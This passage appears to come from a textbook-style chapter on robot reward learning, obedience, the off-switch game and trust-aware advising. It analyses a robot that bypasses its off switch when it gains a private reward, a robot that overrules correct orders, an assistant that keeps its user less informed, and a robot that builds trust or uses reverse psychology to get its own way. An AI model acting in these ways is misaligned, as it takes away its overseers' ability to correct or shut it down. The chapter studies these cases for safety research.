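In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot that cannot explain a push takes this as a sign that it is missing something and asks the person for "feature traces". To teach it about the laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in a few other directions and from other heights.

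Each trace tells the robot that nearness to the laptop, written φ, falls from one position to the next. A neural network learns φ from pairs of positions, s and s′, using another form of noisily rational choice:

P(s is nearer than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace with 20 positions gives 190 such pairs, so a few movements yield a lot of data. The training also treats all starting points as equally near and all end points as equally far. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. If that push reduced nearness from 0.7 to 0.2, the original update with α = 1 gives nearness a weight of −0.5, and the robot plans a path around the laptop.

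Bobu and colleagues compared this with the usual alternative, in which people demonstrate the whole task and a network learns the reward directly from the positions of the arm and the objects. In experiments with a real arm and in a user study in simulation, learning from traces took much less human input and produced rewards that worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to teaching an objective from scratch, one feature at a time.

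The method assumes that the person knows which aspect of the task they were correcting and can show it by moving the arm. Distance from an object is easy to show this way, but a preference such as slowing down near one is harder. In the tests on the real arm, the network also learned misleading patterns when it received both positions and orientations, so the researchers had to decide which kind of information mattered and give it only that.

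### Separating wants from errors

The robot's confidence can also be low because its model of the person is wrong. For example, the person may push clumsily in a way the model doesn't expect. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature.

A simulation by Losey and colleagues shows why this is hard to resolve. The simulated person wants the cup lower but tends to pull it towards their body while pushing down. Someone who likes the cup close could make the same movements. Because the pull is consistent, the robot cannot distinguish it from a preference, however many pushes it observes.

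Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The robot sees only the result:

planner(R) = behaviour

Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given the right planner. Four accounts of a person who pushes a cup away from a laptop illustrate the range of possible combinations of reward function and planner.

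| What the person wants | How the person chooses what to do |
|---|---|
| To keep the laptop dry | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| To get the laptop wet | By doing the reverse of what a sensible person with that aim would do |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that no goal would change |
| To make exactly these movements | By doing whatever is rewarded at once |

All four accounts predict the same pushes in every room and with every cup, so even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not help the robot choose between them. This makes the problem worse than the familiar ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

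The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. To get the second account from the first, one reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that reverses it back:

(−planner)(−R) = planner(−(−R)) = planner(R)

The two reversals add almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites. The accounts based on habit and immediate reward are also among the shortest, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible account is longer because it must also describe the details of human error. In one well-known experiment, for example, an irrelevant number affected what people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine.

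The proofs require a programming language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are longer, and support this with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

They reply by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The arm that learns from pushes already relies on one such assumption, that people push roughly towards what they want. This rules out someone who wants to get the laptop wet but always does the opposite of what they want.

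How much to assume about a person's rationality remains an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann think a fixed model of noisy rationality assumes too much, because it treats systematic errors as preferences. They see more promise in starting from noisy rationality and letting the model of the person's planning adapt to the data. Another approach treats apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone can work this out in practice, and they object that it equates human goals with those of evolution.

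Asking the person what they want helps only if the robot assumes that people mostly mean what they say. An answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against their own wishes might also lie about them. For a household arm the assumption is reasonable, and the stranger accounts in the table are not a practical danger. The pull towards the body is a more realistic problem, because both explanations of it are plausible. One question might show which is right, provided the robot has a feature for distance from the person.

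### Adding words to a push

Recent methods use language to help the robot understand the reason for a push. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for semi-autonomous machines, combines physical corrections with spoken or written explanations. The push shows precisely how the path should change, and the words help explain why. The robot's objective is still a weighted sum of features, and the robot still interprets pushes as noisily rational choices.

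A spoken remark can help a robot infer why a person pushed its arm. Suppose a push lowers the cup and also moves it away from a laptop, and the robot assigns equal probability to each reason. The person then says "careful with the computer". If the robot's model makes this remark nine times as likely from someone protecting the laptop as from someone who wants the cup lower, the probability that the laptop was the reason rises from 50 to 90 percent. The robot can then apply most of its update to the cup's distance from the laptop, even if the push changed the cup's height more.

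Words used in this way still require the robot to have a feature for laptops. The same is true of the questions in Merker and colleagues' mug experiment, where the robot could name only a feature it already had. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further and lets people change the list of features. Its system, FLEX, uses language models to turn a verbal correction into one of three operations:

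- **Add** a feature that is missing, such as distance from the laptop.
- **Generalise** a feature that is too specific, for instance from this laptop to any electronic device.
- **Mask** a feature that is irrelevant, such as height.

The robot then learns the weights for the edited list from demonstrations. The researchers tested FLEX in two-dimensional navigation, in tabletop tasks with a seven-jointed arm, and in a study where people corrected a real robot in their own words. Masking can prevent the false lesson about height, because a robot that leaves height out of its objective cannot mistake a sideways push for a request about height.

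A sentence can introduce something that already has a name much faster than a feature trace can. But "keep away from the laptop" does not specify how far away, whereas a trace shows the distance at which the person felt comfortable. Language and movement therefore seem more useful together than alone.

People can also correct a robot by changing its surroundings, an approach that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) explores. In the laptop example, if someone objects to a path but accepts the same path once the laptop is gone, the laptop was probably the reason for the objection. A push alone cannot provide this comparison because it changes only the path.

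A language model may also supply some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for, since people write a great deal about one another's motives and mistakes. Most people would agree that coffee should stay away from laptops, so a model could suggest the cup's distance from the laptop as a feature before anyone had pushed the arm. General knowledge helps less with preferences that differ from person to person, such as how close to their body someone likes a hot cup. If the model adds a plausible feature that the person doesn't care about, the robot may be less able to detect the mistake, because the extra feature gives it another way to explain each push.

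## When a robot should follow an order it believes is mistaken

A robot arm with impedance control gives way to a push even if its model can't explain it, but a robot can choose whether to follow a spoken order. If it has inferred what someone wants, it may calculate that their order won't achieve it. Deference means following the order anyway, or leaving the decision to the person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

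Their model is an assistance game in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it chooses. The person is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. Each step is a new situation that earlier actions do not affect. Milli and colleagues measure two things:

obedience = probability that the robot does what the person ordered

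gain from autonomy = average of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action)

Suppose a cleaning robot has time for one room a day, and its owner always wants the same one, either the kitchen or the hall. The owner names the right room 80 percent of the time. The right room earns 1 point and the wrong one earns nothing, so a robot that always obeys averages 0.8. A robot that starts with no idea which room the owner wants, but knows how often the owner errs, should go by the majority of the orders so far. On the third day, this rule gives the following results.

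| What happens on the third day | Chance | Effect compared with obeying |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows the order | 84% | None |
| It overrules a mistaken order | 12.8% | Gains 1 point |
| It overrules a correct order | 3.2% | Loses 1 point |

The gain from autonomy is 0.128 − 0.032 = 0.096. After many days the robot almost always knows the right room, so the gain approaches its maximum of 0.2. The robot's obedience falls to 80 percent, which is how often the owner's order is right.

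Milli and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in general. A robot with a correct model picks the action with the highest expected reward given every order so far. Because obeying is always an option, on average it cannot do worse than a robot that always obeys, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. When the person errs often, the robot's advantage over an obedient one is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because mistaken orders are poorer evidence of what the person wants.

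### When the robot's model leaves something out

Now suppose the owner wants the hall cleaned on the 30 percent of days when visitors are coming and the kitchen on all other days. The robot has no feature for visitors. If the owner still names the right room 80 percent of the time, 62 percent of the orders are for the kitchen. The robot concludes that the owner always wants the kitchen, grows more confident of this as orders accumulate, and treats every order for the hall as a mistake. It then cleans the right room on 70 percent of days, compared with 80 percent for a robot that always obeys.

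A robot disobeys too often if its model of the person's preferences leaves out a feature that matters to them, and it can do worse than a robot that follows every order. Milli and colleagues found this in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. In his later account of these simulations, Hadfield-Menell compares the results at the start, after 10 steps and after 100. A robot with missing features was too disobedient from the start and was still overruling correct orders after 100 steps. Irrelevant extra features did no harm at first. After 10 steps they made the robot too obedient, so it followed mistaken orders it could have corrected, but by 100 steps this problem had disappeared.

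The cleaning robot would show the same difference if it also tracked the weather. It would have to learn separately what the owner wants on wet and dry days, so it would take longer to start overruling orders, but it would eventually do so. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Their result assumes that the robot has all the features that matter. If one is still missing, an irrelevant feature may hide the omission, as it can when a robot arm interprets pushes.

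### Testing the model on early orders

A robot arm can suspect that it is missing a feature when much of the force a person applies to it has no effect it can measure. A robot that takes orders can suspect the same when no set of feature weights could justify an order. Suppose a robot has two features and three options. The first option scores −1 on both features, the second scores 0 on both, and the third scores 1 on both. Whatever the weights, the second option never beats both of the others. If the person orders it, they have either made a mistake or considered a feature the robot lacks.

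Milli and colleagues turn this into a test for a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights under which the orders so far were most probable, with no prior. They prove that such a robot follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best option, as long as the estimate is allowed to be large enough. The robot in their simulation always obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it ever received. If its answer often differs from the order, it keeps obeying from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. This robot did better than the same robot without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

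Passing the test doesn't prove that the list of features is complete. In the simulations, a robot that lacked one of the ten features would still pass, because when ten randomly chosen options are described by nine features, each option is the best one under some set of weights. The cleaning robot whose features leave out visitors would also pass, since an order for either room makes sense by itself.

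With the maximum likelihood estimate, the robot can also misjudge how rational the person is without harm, because the error multiplies all the weights by the same number and doesn't change the ranking of the options.

All of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations, in which no real person gave the robots orders. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

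### The off-switch game

A robot may have a reason to resist an order to switch off, because once it is off it cannot fetch coffee or achieve almost any other objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot would leave its switch alone. Their robot is considering one action and has three choices. It can bypass the person and act at once, for example by disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth.

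Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the person never makes a mistake, they allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad:

acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot should wait, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other choices and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

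A person who makes the wrong decision with probability e blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

waiting: 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This equals 4 when e = 0.3, so waiting has no advantage at that point. If the robot acted on its own best guess, it would also be wrong 30 percent of the time. When a good action helps as much as a bad one hurts, whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide. A robot that is 99 percent sure of an action should therefore wait only for someone who errs in fewer than 1 percent of decisions.

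Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since the best response to a shutdown request may differ between them.

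How often a person makes mistakes also depends on the stakes. A noisily rational person with a rationality coefficient of 0.2 would misjudge an action worth +10 or −10 about 12 percent of the time, so the robot should wait for the person's decision. If the action is worth only +1 or −1, the same person errs about 45 percent of the time, and the robot does better to act without asking. On this model, the robot should therefore ask before important actions but not before trivial ones.

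For a belief in the shape of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice:

advantage = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, sometimes overruled it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the noisy-rationality formula, and shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

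Too much uncertainty can make a robot less useful, because it also uses its estimate of what the human wants to decide which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs a robot for customers with varied tastes. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

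The game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself.

### A robot that gains from acting

The robot in this game has no interests of its own. To see how much depends on that, give it a private reward b whenever the action goes ahead, such as a bonus for each completed delivery. This extension is new and does not appear in *The Off-Switch Game*. With a person who never errs, the robot's choices are now worth:

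acting at once: 4 + b

waiting: 7 + 0.7b

If the robot waits, it earns the bonus b only 70 percent of the time, because the person blocks the action in the other 30 percent of cases. The robot stops deferring once b exceeds 10, and the person then gets 4 on average instead of 7.

At that point the private reward is larger than the harm a bad action does, so the robot would go ahead even if it knew the action was bad. The threshold stays at 10 however likely the action is to be good. Making the robot less certain of what the person wants therefore has no effect here, although that uncertainty produces deference in the original game.

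Human error lowers the threshold quickly.

| Chance that the person errs, e | Private reward above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 |

A bonus of 3 makes no difference when the person never errs, but it is enough to make the robot bypass someone who errs one time in five.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly objects that the off-switch result depends on a robot that is already trying to serve the person, and it calls making such a robot a difficult open problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the robot shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button and neither prevents nor causes the press. If this works, a robot with a large private reward would still defer.

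### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. But a robot with more sensors or faster computation will often know things its partner doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They keep the common payoff and assume the person is perfectly rational, yet find that the robot should sometimes act without asking.

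In their main example, a person wants a software assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains code that works on one version or the other, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
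|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person knows only which version their computer runs. The code is worth −1 on average on 1.0, so they stop it, and 2 on average on 2.0, so they allow it. This gives an overall average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run code for 1.0 immediately and wait only when it has code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Running the older code without asking does little harm even on the wrong computer, and the person can now infer from being asked that the code is for 2.0.

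Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision, even if neither knows the full situation. The same holds if one side can tell the other everything it has observed. If the assistant could name the type of code, it would lose nothing by always deferring, because the person could allow the code exactly when it matched the computer, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

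Giving the person more information, but not all of it, can instead make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person gets to decide less often. Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one more possible message.

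These policies require the person to work out what the assistant's waiting means. Many people would not do this, so Garber and colleagues also model someone who ignores the waiting. Giving this person more information can again make the assistant wait less. It can also lower the payoff, so an assistant built to help might have a reason to keep the person less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that there is reason to object to a robot acting without asking even when this raises the shared payoff, because the payoff may leave out part of what the person wants, and the person then loses the chance to step in. Their results describe a single round, and they do not know how often such cases arise in practice. They also assume that asking does not lower the payoff. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game require this assumption. In the example with +10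 and −10, the advantage of waiting for a faultless person is 3 points, so it disappears if the interruption lowers the person's payoff by 3 points or more.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) tries to make the robot defer in this setting by adding terms to its objective. One term penalises any first move that permanently removes later options. The paper proves that a small set of such terms guarantees deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, without requiring the robot to be uncertain about what the person wants.

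### Explaining a refusal

A robot that overrules an order should be able to explain why. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues that values inferred from behaviour do not enable it to do so. People judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, the norms that applied and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The paper argues that inverse reinforcement learning gives a robot no explicit values or rules that someone could inspect and change. It also argues that people should be able to correct a robot while it is acting, before a mistake gets worse.

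If the cleaning robot tells its owner it has concluded that the kitchen always comes first, the owner can correct it in one sentence by mentioning visitors. Otherwise, the owner sees only a robot that ignores orders to clean the hall.

Arnold and colleagues also point out that a robot may learn from people who behave badly. In their example, a shop sells a trinket for 30 dollars that is worth 60 dollars to an agent. Buying it gains the agent 30 dollars. Stealing it gains 60, less a penalty of 100 if the shop catches the agent, so stealing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30 percent. A robot that infers its objective from agents who steal for this reason will learn to steal.

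The objection is weaker against robots whose features have names. Yuan and colleagues' scouts, for instance, could show their commander the weights they had inferred. But weights cannot express every norm. In a weighted sum, a large enough benefit outweighs any penalty for theft, whereas most people think a shopper should not steal even a very valuable trinket.

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid design that represents legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and uses them in making decisions. They support it with arguments and invented examples but do not test it on people. Written principles can be incomplete, as driving objectives are. For example, a rule that a robot may question an order to stop but never block it would bind even a robot with a large private reward, but it would also require the car to stop when the toddler orders it to.

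## A search mission where person and robot weigh safety and time differently

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, which can act without asking, the adviser in Bhat and colleagues' search mission can only make recommendations, so its influence depends on how far the person trusts it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, students played a soldier who searches 40 buildings in a simulated town. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a book chapter, describes the same mission with a 25-minute limit and gunmen in 23 of the buildings. The soldier loses 5 points of health each time he meets gunmen without the protection of an armoured vehicle, which takes about 15 seconds to bring up. Someone who never used the vehicle would lose 115 points of health, and someone who always used it would spend about 10 of the 25 minutes waiting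 for it.

The person and the robot each put their own weight w on health, and neither weight is the true one. Yuan and colleagues gave their commanders fixed percentages to pursue, but here the researchers told participants only to limit injury and finish quickly, and let them decide how much delay to accept to avoid an injury.

### Trust and following advice

The robot treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that changes after every building. It describes that number with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β, whose average is

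trust = α / (α + β)

If the recommended action turned out at least as well for the person as the alternative would have, it counts as a success and α rises by a fixed amount. Otherwise it counts as a failure and β rises by another amount. Suppose α and β both start at 5, a success adds 1 to α, and a failure adds 2 to β. Trust then starts at 0.5. A first success would raise it to 0.55, and a first failure would lower it to 0.42.

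The starting values and the two step sizes differ between people. The model comes from an earlier experiment by Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022). *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* sorted the participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others, and expected less of the robot from the start.

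Trust then determines how often the person follows a recommendation:

P(follow) = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is the current level of trust, and q is the probability that a noisily rational person would choose the recommended action without advice. With probability t, the person follows the recommendation. Otherwise they decide for themselves and may still choose the same action.

### What one rejection reveals

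In this example, a building has a 30 percent chance of containing a threat. An injury and the delay each have a cost of 10, as in the chapter's simulations. The robot has a weight of 0.5 and recommends going in unprotected. It assigns equal probability to the person's weight being 0.8 or 0.5. With trust at 0.5 and a rationality coefficient of 1, the two possibilities compare as follows.

| Person's weight on health | Average penalty unprotected | Penalty with the vehicle | Chance of choosing the vehicle without advice | Chance of rejecting the advice |
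|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.9% | 1.5% |

If the person rejects the advice and calls the vehicle, Bayes' rule gives

P(0.8 | rejection) = 0.299 / (0.299 + 0.015) = 0.95

The robot's average estimate of the person's weight is now 0.79. At this building, the vehicle is the better choice for anyone whose weight is above 0.77. A robot that adopted this estimate as its own weight and considered only the current building would therefore recommend the vehicle the next time it got a 30 percent reading.

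The robot learns much less when the person accepts its advice. If the person had followed the advice, the probability the robot assigned to 0.8 would have fallen only from 50 to 42 percent, because someone who wants the vehicle may still go along with a robot they trust. With trust at 0.9, the probability would have fallen to 49 percent. Trust does not affect the result after a rejection, because it reduces the chance of rejecting by the same factor under either value. A trusted robot therefore learns about a person's preferences mainly when they overrule it.

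The calculation also assumes that people weigh risks as the formula does. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) replaced the noisily rational model of choice with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people misjudge risks. The new model predicted people's actions more accurately and improved the team's performance. In the search mission, someone with a weight of 0.75 should go in unprotected when the chance of gunmen is 30 percent. If they act as if the chance were 35 percent, they will want the vehicle, and the robot will mistake their exaggerated fear of gunmen for a stronger wish to avoid injury. It is doubtful whether the robot should adopt this apparent preference, since accurate information might make it go away.

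### Planning to be trusted

Trust is the state in the robot's Markov decision process, so the robot balances the reward from each recommendation against how much the person will trust it at later buildings. At the 30 percent building, a person with a weight of 0.8 accepts the advice to go in unprotected 70 percent of the time if trust is 0.5 and 88 percent if it is 0.8. That increase in trust lowers the average penalty from 2.55 to 1.92, calculated with a robot weight of 0.5.

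Planning of this kind can work well when both sides want the same thing. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm move bottles, a can and a glass while a person could step in at any moment. The robot treated its partner's trust as a hidden variable. It began with the bottles, where a mistake would matter least, and left the glass until last. Among people who worked with the real arm, those paired with this robot never stepped in for the can, and they stepped in for the glass 71 percent less often than those paired with a robot that ignored its effect on trust.

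A robot whose weights differ from its partner's could use the same technique to get its own way, by giving agreeable advice when little is at stake and using the resulting trust to pursue its own goal. A cruder form of manipulation is to exploit people's distrust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that could do this unless its objective explicitly rewarded gaining trust. Adding that reward barely affected the team's performance when trust started at 0.67, but when it started at 0.33, performance fell in some cases because the robot sacrificed it to gain trust.

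The rule for following advice in the search mission removes the incentive for reverse psychology. The person takes an action with probability (1 − t) × q if the robot doesn't recommend it, and recommending it always adds t to that probability. The robot's best way to get the person to do something at that building is therefore to recommend it. Bhat and colleagues conclude that no separate reward for trust is needed, provided that the robot's weights match the person's. If the weights differ, the robot still has a reason to cultivate trust for its own ends.

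### Two experiments

Each participant in the experiments completed three missions, one with each of three advisers, in varying order and without knowing which was which:

- **The non-learner** assumes that the person's weights are the same as its own.
- **The non-adaptive learner** infers the person's weights and uses them to predict trust and choices, but still makes the recommendations that are best by its own weights.
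- **The adaptive learner** infers the person's weights and adopts them.

After every building, participants reported their trust on a slider while the mission clock was paused. The two experiments used different priors. For the first, with 30 students, the researchers ran the learning method on data from earlier players of the same game and averaged the results to get an informed prior, which leaned towards saving health. For the second, with 24 students, they gave every weight the same probability. The table lists the averages for the non-learner, the non-adaptive learner and the adaptive learner, in that order.

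| Measure | Informed prior, 30 people | Uniform prior, 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.45, 0.65 |
| Trust after the last building | 0.81, 0.76, 0.76 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0, 35.3, 36.0 | 28.2, 28.7, 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the adviser, 7-point scale | 4.3, 4.1, 3.7 | 2.2, 2.4, 3.6 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 36.9, 34.5, 39.0 | 38.2, 39.8, 31.1 |
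| Team performance | 61.5, 60.3, 55.8 | 45.9, 49.1, 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner scored significantly higher on trust, agreement and willingness to rely, and participants felt less frustrated with it and rated their own performance higher. Explanations had not increased trust in this way for Yuan and colleagues' scouts. The non-adaptive learner did barely better than the non-learner. It had the same opportunity as the adaptive learner to learn people's preferences but did not act on them.

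With the informed prior, adopting the person's weights brought no measurable benefit. The only significant difference was that participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it harder to predict. That is plausible, but with this many measures, a single significant result could also be due to chance.

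Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference between the experiments to how much the robot had left to learn. The informed prior came from students at the same university playing the same game, so it was already close to what most participants wanted. The non-learner with this prior earned more trust (0.73) than the adaptive learner that started with no information (0.65). The comparison is loose because different people took part, but it suggests that when users are alike, a good estimate of their average preferences can replace learning each person's. The researchers expect such an average to be much harder to find for a more varied population.

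The fixed advisers in the second experiment may also have been unusually poor. In a first report on the task, with 12 engineering students, Bhat and colleagues also used the uniform prior to set the fixed advisers' weights, so those weights averaged 0.5. With the simulation's costs, a robot with a weight of 0.5 never has a reason to recommend the vehicle, because it treats even a certain injury as no worse than the delay. If the 24-person experiment followed the same procedure, it shows that learning each person's weights beats a bad default, but it did not compare such learning with a reasonable guess that safety usually comes first.

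There is also less evidence than the number of publications suggests. The chapter presents its experiment as a test of its simulations, but its results table is identical to the one from the 24-person experiment, so the chapter reports the same data rather than a replication. The 12 engineering students may also be among those 24, since the report on them mentions that data collection was continuing.

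### When good advice looks bad

The chapter's simulations vary the level of danger and the pairing of the person's and robot's weights, both of which the experiments held constant. When threats were present in 70 percent of buildings, a cautious person had very little trust in a risk-taking robot by the end of the mission. The same mismatch reduced trust much less when only 30 percent of buildings had threats. Bhat and colleagues conclude that trust requires aligned values only when the risk is high.

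The trust model explains this result. Suppose a robot always recommends going in unprotected, and its partner puts a weight of 0.8 on safety. The advice looks right whenever the building has no threat. If 30 percent of buildings have threats, the advice looks right 70 percent of the time, and trust approaches 0.7 if successes and failures count equally. If 70 percent have threats, trust approaches 0.3. A reckless robot can therefore keep a cautious person's trust where threats are rare, because its advice seldom looks wrong.

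Good advice can reduce trust for the same reason. At the building with a 30 percent chance of a threat, the vehicle is the best choice for a person who puts a weight of 0.8 on health, and a robot with the same weight recommends it. Seven times out of ten there is no threat inside, so the person has lost time for nothing and trust falls. For this person, the best advice usually looks wrong in hindsight whenever the chance of a threat is between 25 and 50 percent. This range widens as the weight on health increases. When Bhat and colleagues gave both partners an extreme aversion to risk, trust was generally very low even though their weights matched.

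They infer that complete alignment is not always best, especially with an extremely cautious person, and suggest looking for a middle ground. Another response would be for the robot to present its record differently. It could tell the person in advance that most of its warnings will prove unnecessary, but that avoiding the real dangers requires accepting them. A simulation with a fixed rule for trust cannot show whether people would then judge the robot differently.

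The conclusion about risk has the same limit, because the researchers programmed the simulated people to judge advice by its results, and the low-risk finding follows largely from that rule. The experiment with real people had threats in 57.5 percent of the buildings, so it tested only the high-risk half of the claim.

People may also lose trust for reasons other than results. In a survey reported in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants rated software assistants that either suggested an action or carried it out. Average trust fell by 1.86 points when an assistant went from intervening as much as its user wanted to intervening too much or too little, even though the task turned out equally well. Participants were also more bothered by an assistant that acted when it should have made a suggestion than by one that only made a suggestion when it should have acted.

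### Did the team do better?

Much work on value alignment assumes that a robot helps its team by adopting its partner's values. The search mission supports this for trust, frustration and perceived performance, but not for measured performance, which was

performance = w × (health left, %) + (1 − w) × (time left, %)

Participants set the weight on a slider before the mission. Someone who chose 0.8 and finished with 60 percent of their health and 30 percent of the time would score 54. The average score rose from 45.9 to 51.6 with the uniform prior and fell from 61.5 to 55.8 with the informed prior, but neither trend was statistically significant. Scores varied so much between participants that a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

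This formula scores each mission by the person's own priorities, so it should favour the adaptive learner if it favours any adviser, which makes the lack of a clear gain informative. Bhat and colleagues attribute it to the screen, which showed participants the chance of a threat and the search time with and without the vehicle. This was usually enough for them to decide without help, so they made much the same choices with all three advisers. The adaptive learner recommended those choices more often, which explains the higher agreement and probably some of the trust, but recommending what people were about to do anyway could not improve the result.

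The formula also doesn't measure whether the participants' priorities suited the mission. A commander who needed the town cleared within 20 minutes would score the same searches differently, and an adviser that adopted a cautious soldier's weights could do worse on the commander's scoring. Bhat and colleagues see a similar conflict in rehabilitation, between a patient's tolerance for pain and their long-term health.

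Performance suffers when the robot acts for itself and its model of the person is wrong. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, found in simulation that a robot that reasoned about its partner's attitude to risk coordinated better than one that assumed a rational partner. Their short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 38 people each played seven rounds of a pursuit game with a robot trained for either a cautious or a daring partner. The researchers made people cautious or daring by varying what they told them about the penalties, and excluded eight people on whom this did not work.

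Robots with the wrong model earned less reward and completed fewer tasks. Cautious people ended up in teams that took more risks, and daring people in teams that took fewer. Participants also rated the mismatched robot as less trustworthy, and their trust declined over time. In the pursuit game, neither partner could succeed by ignoring the other, whereas a soldier who disagreed with the adviser could overrule it. That difference probably explains why a mismatch lowered performance in the pursuit game but not clearly in the search mission. The pursuit game shows only that a robot has to predict its partner's attitude correctly, not that it should adopt it.

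### Agreeing with people and correcting them

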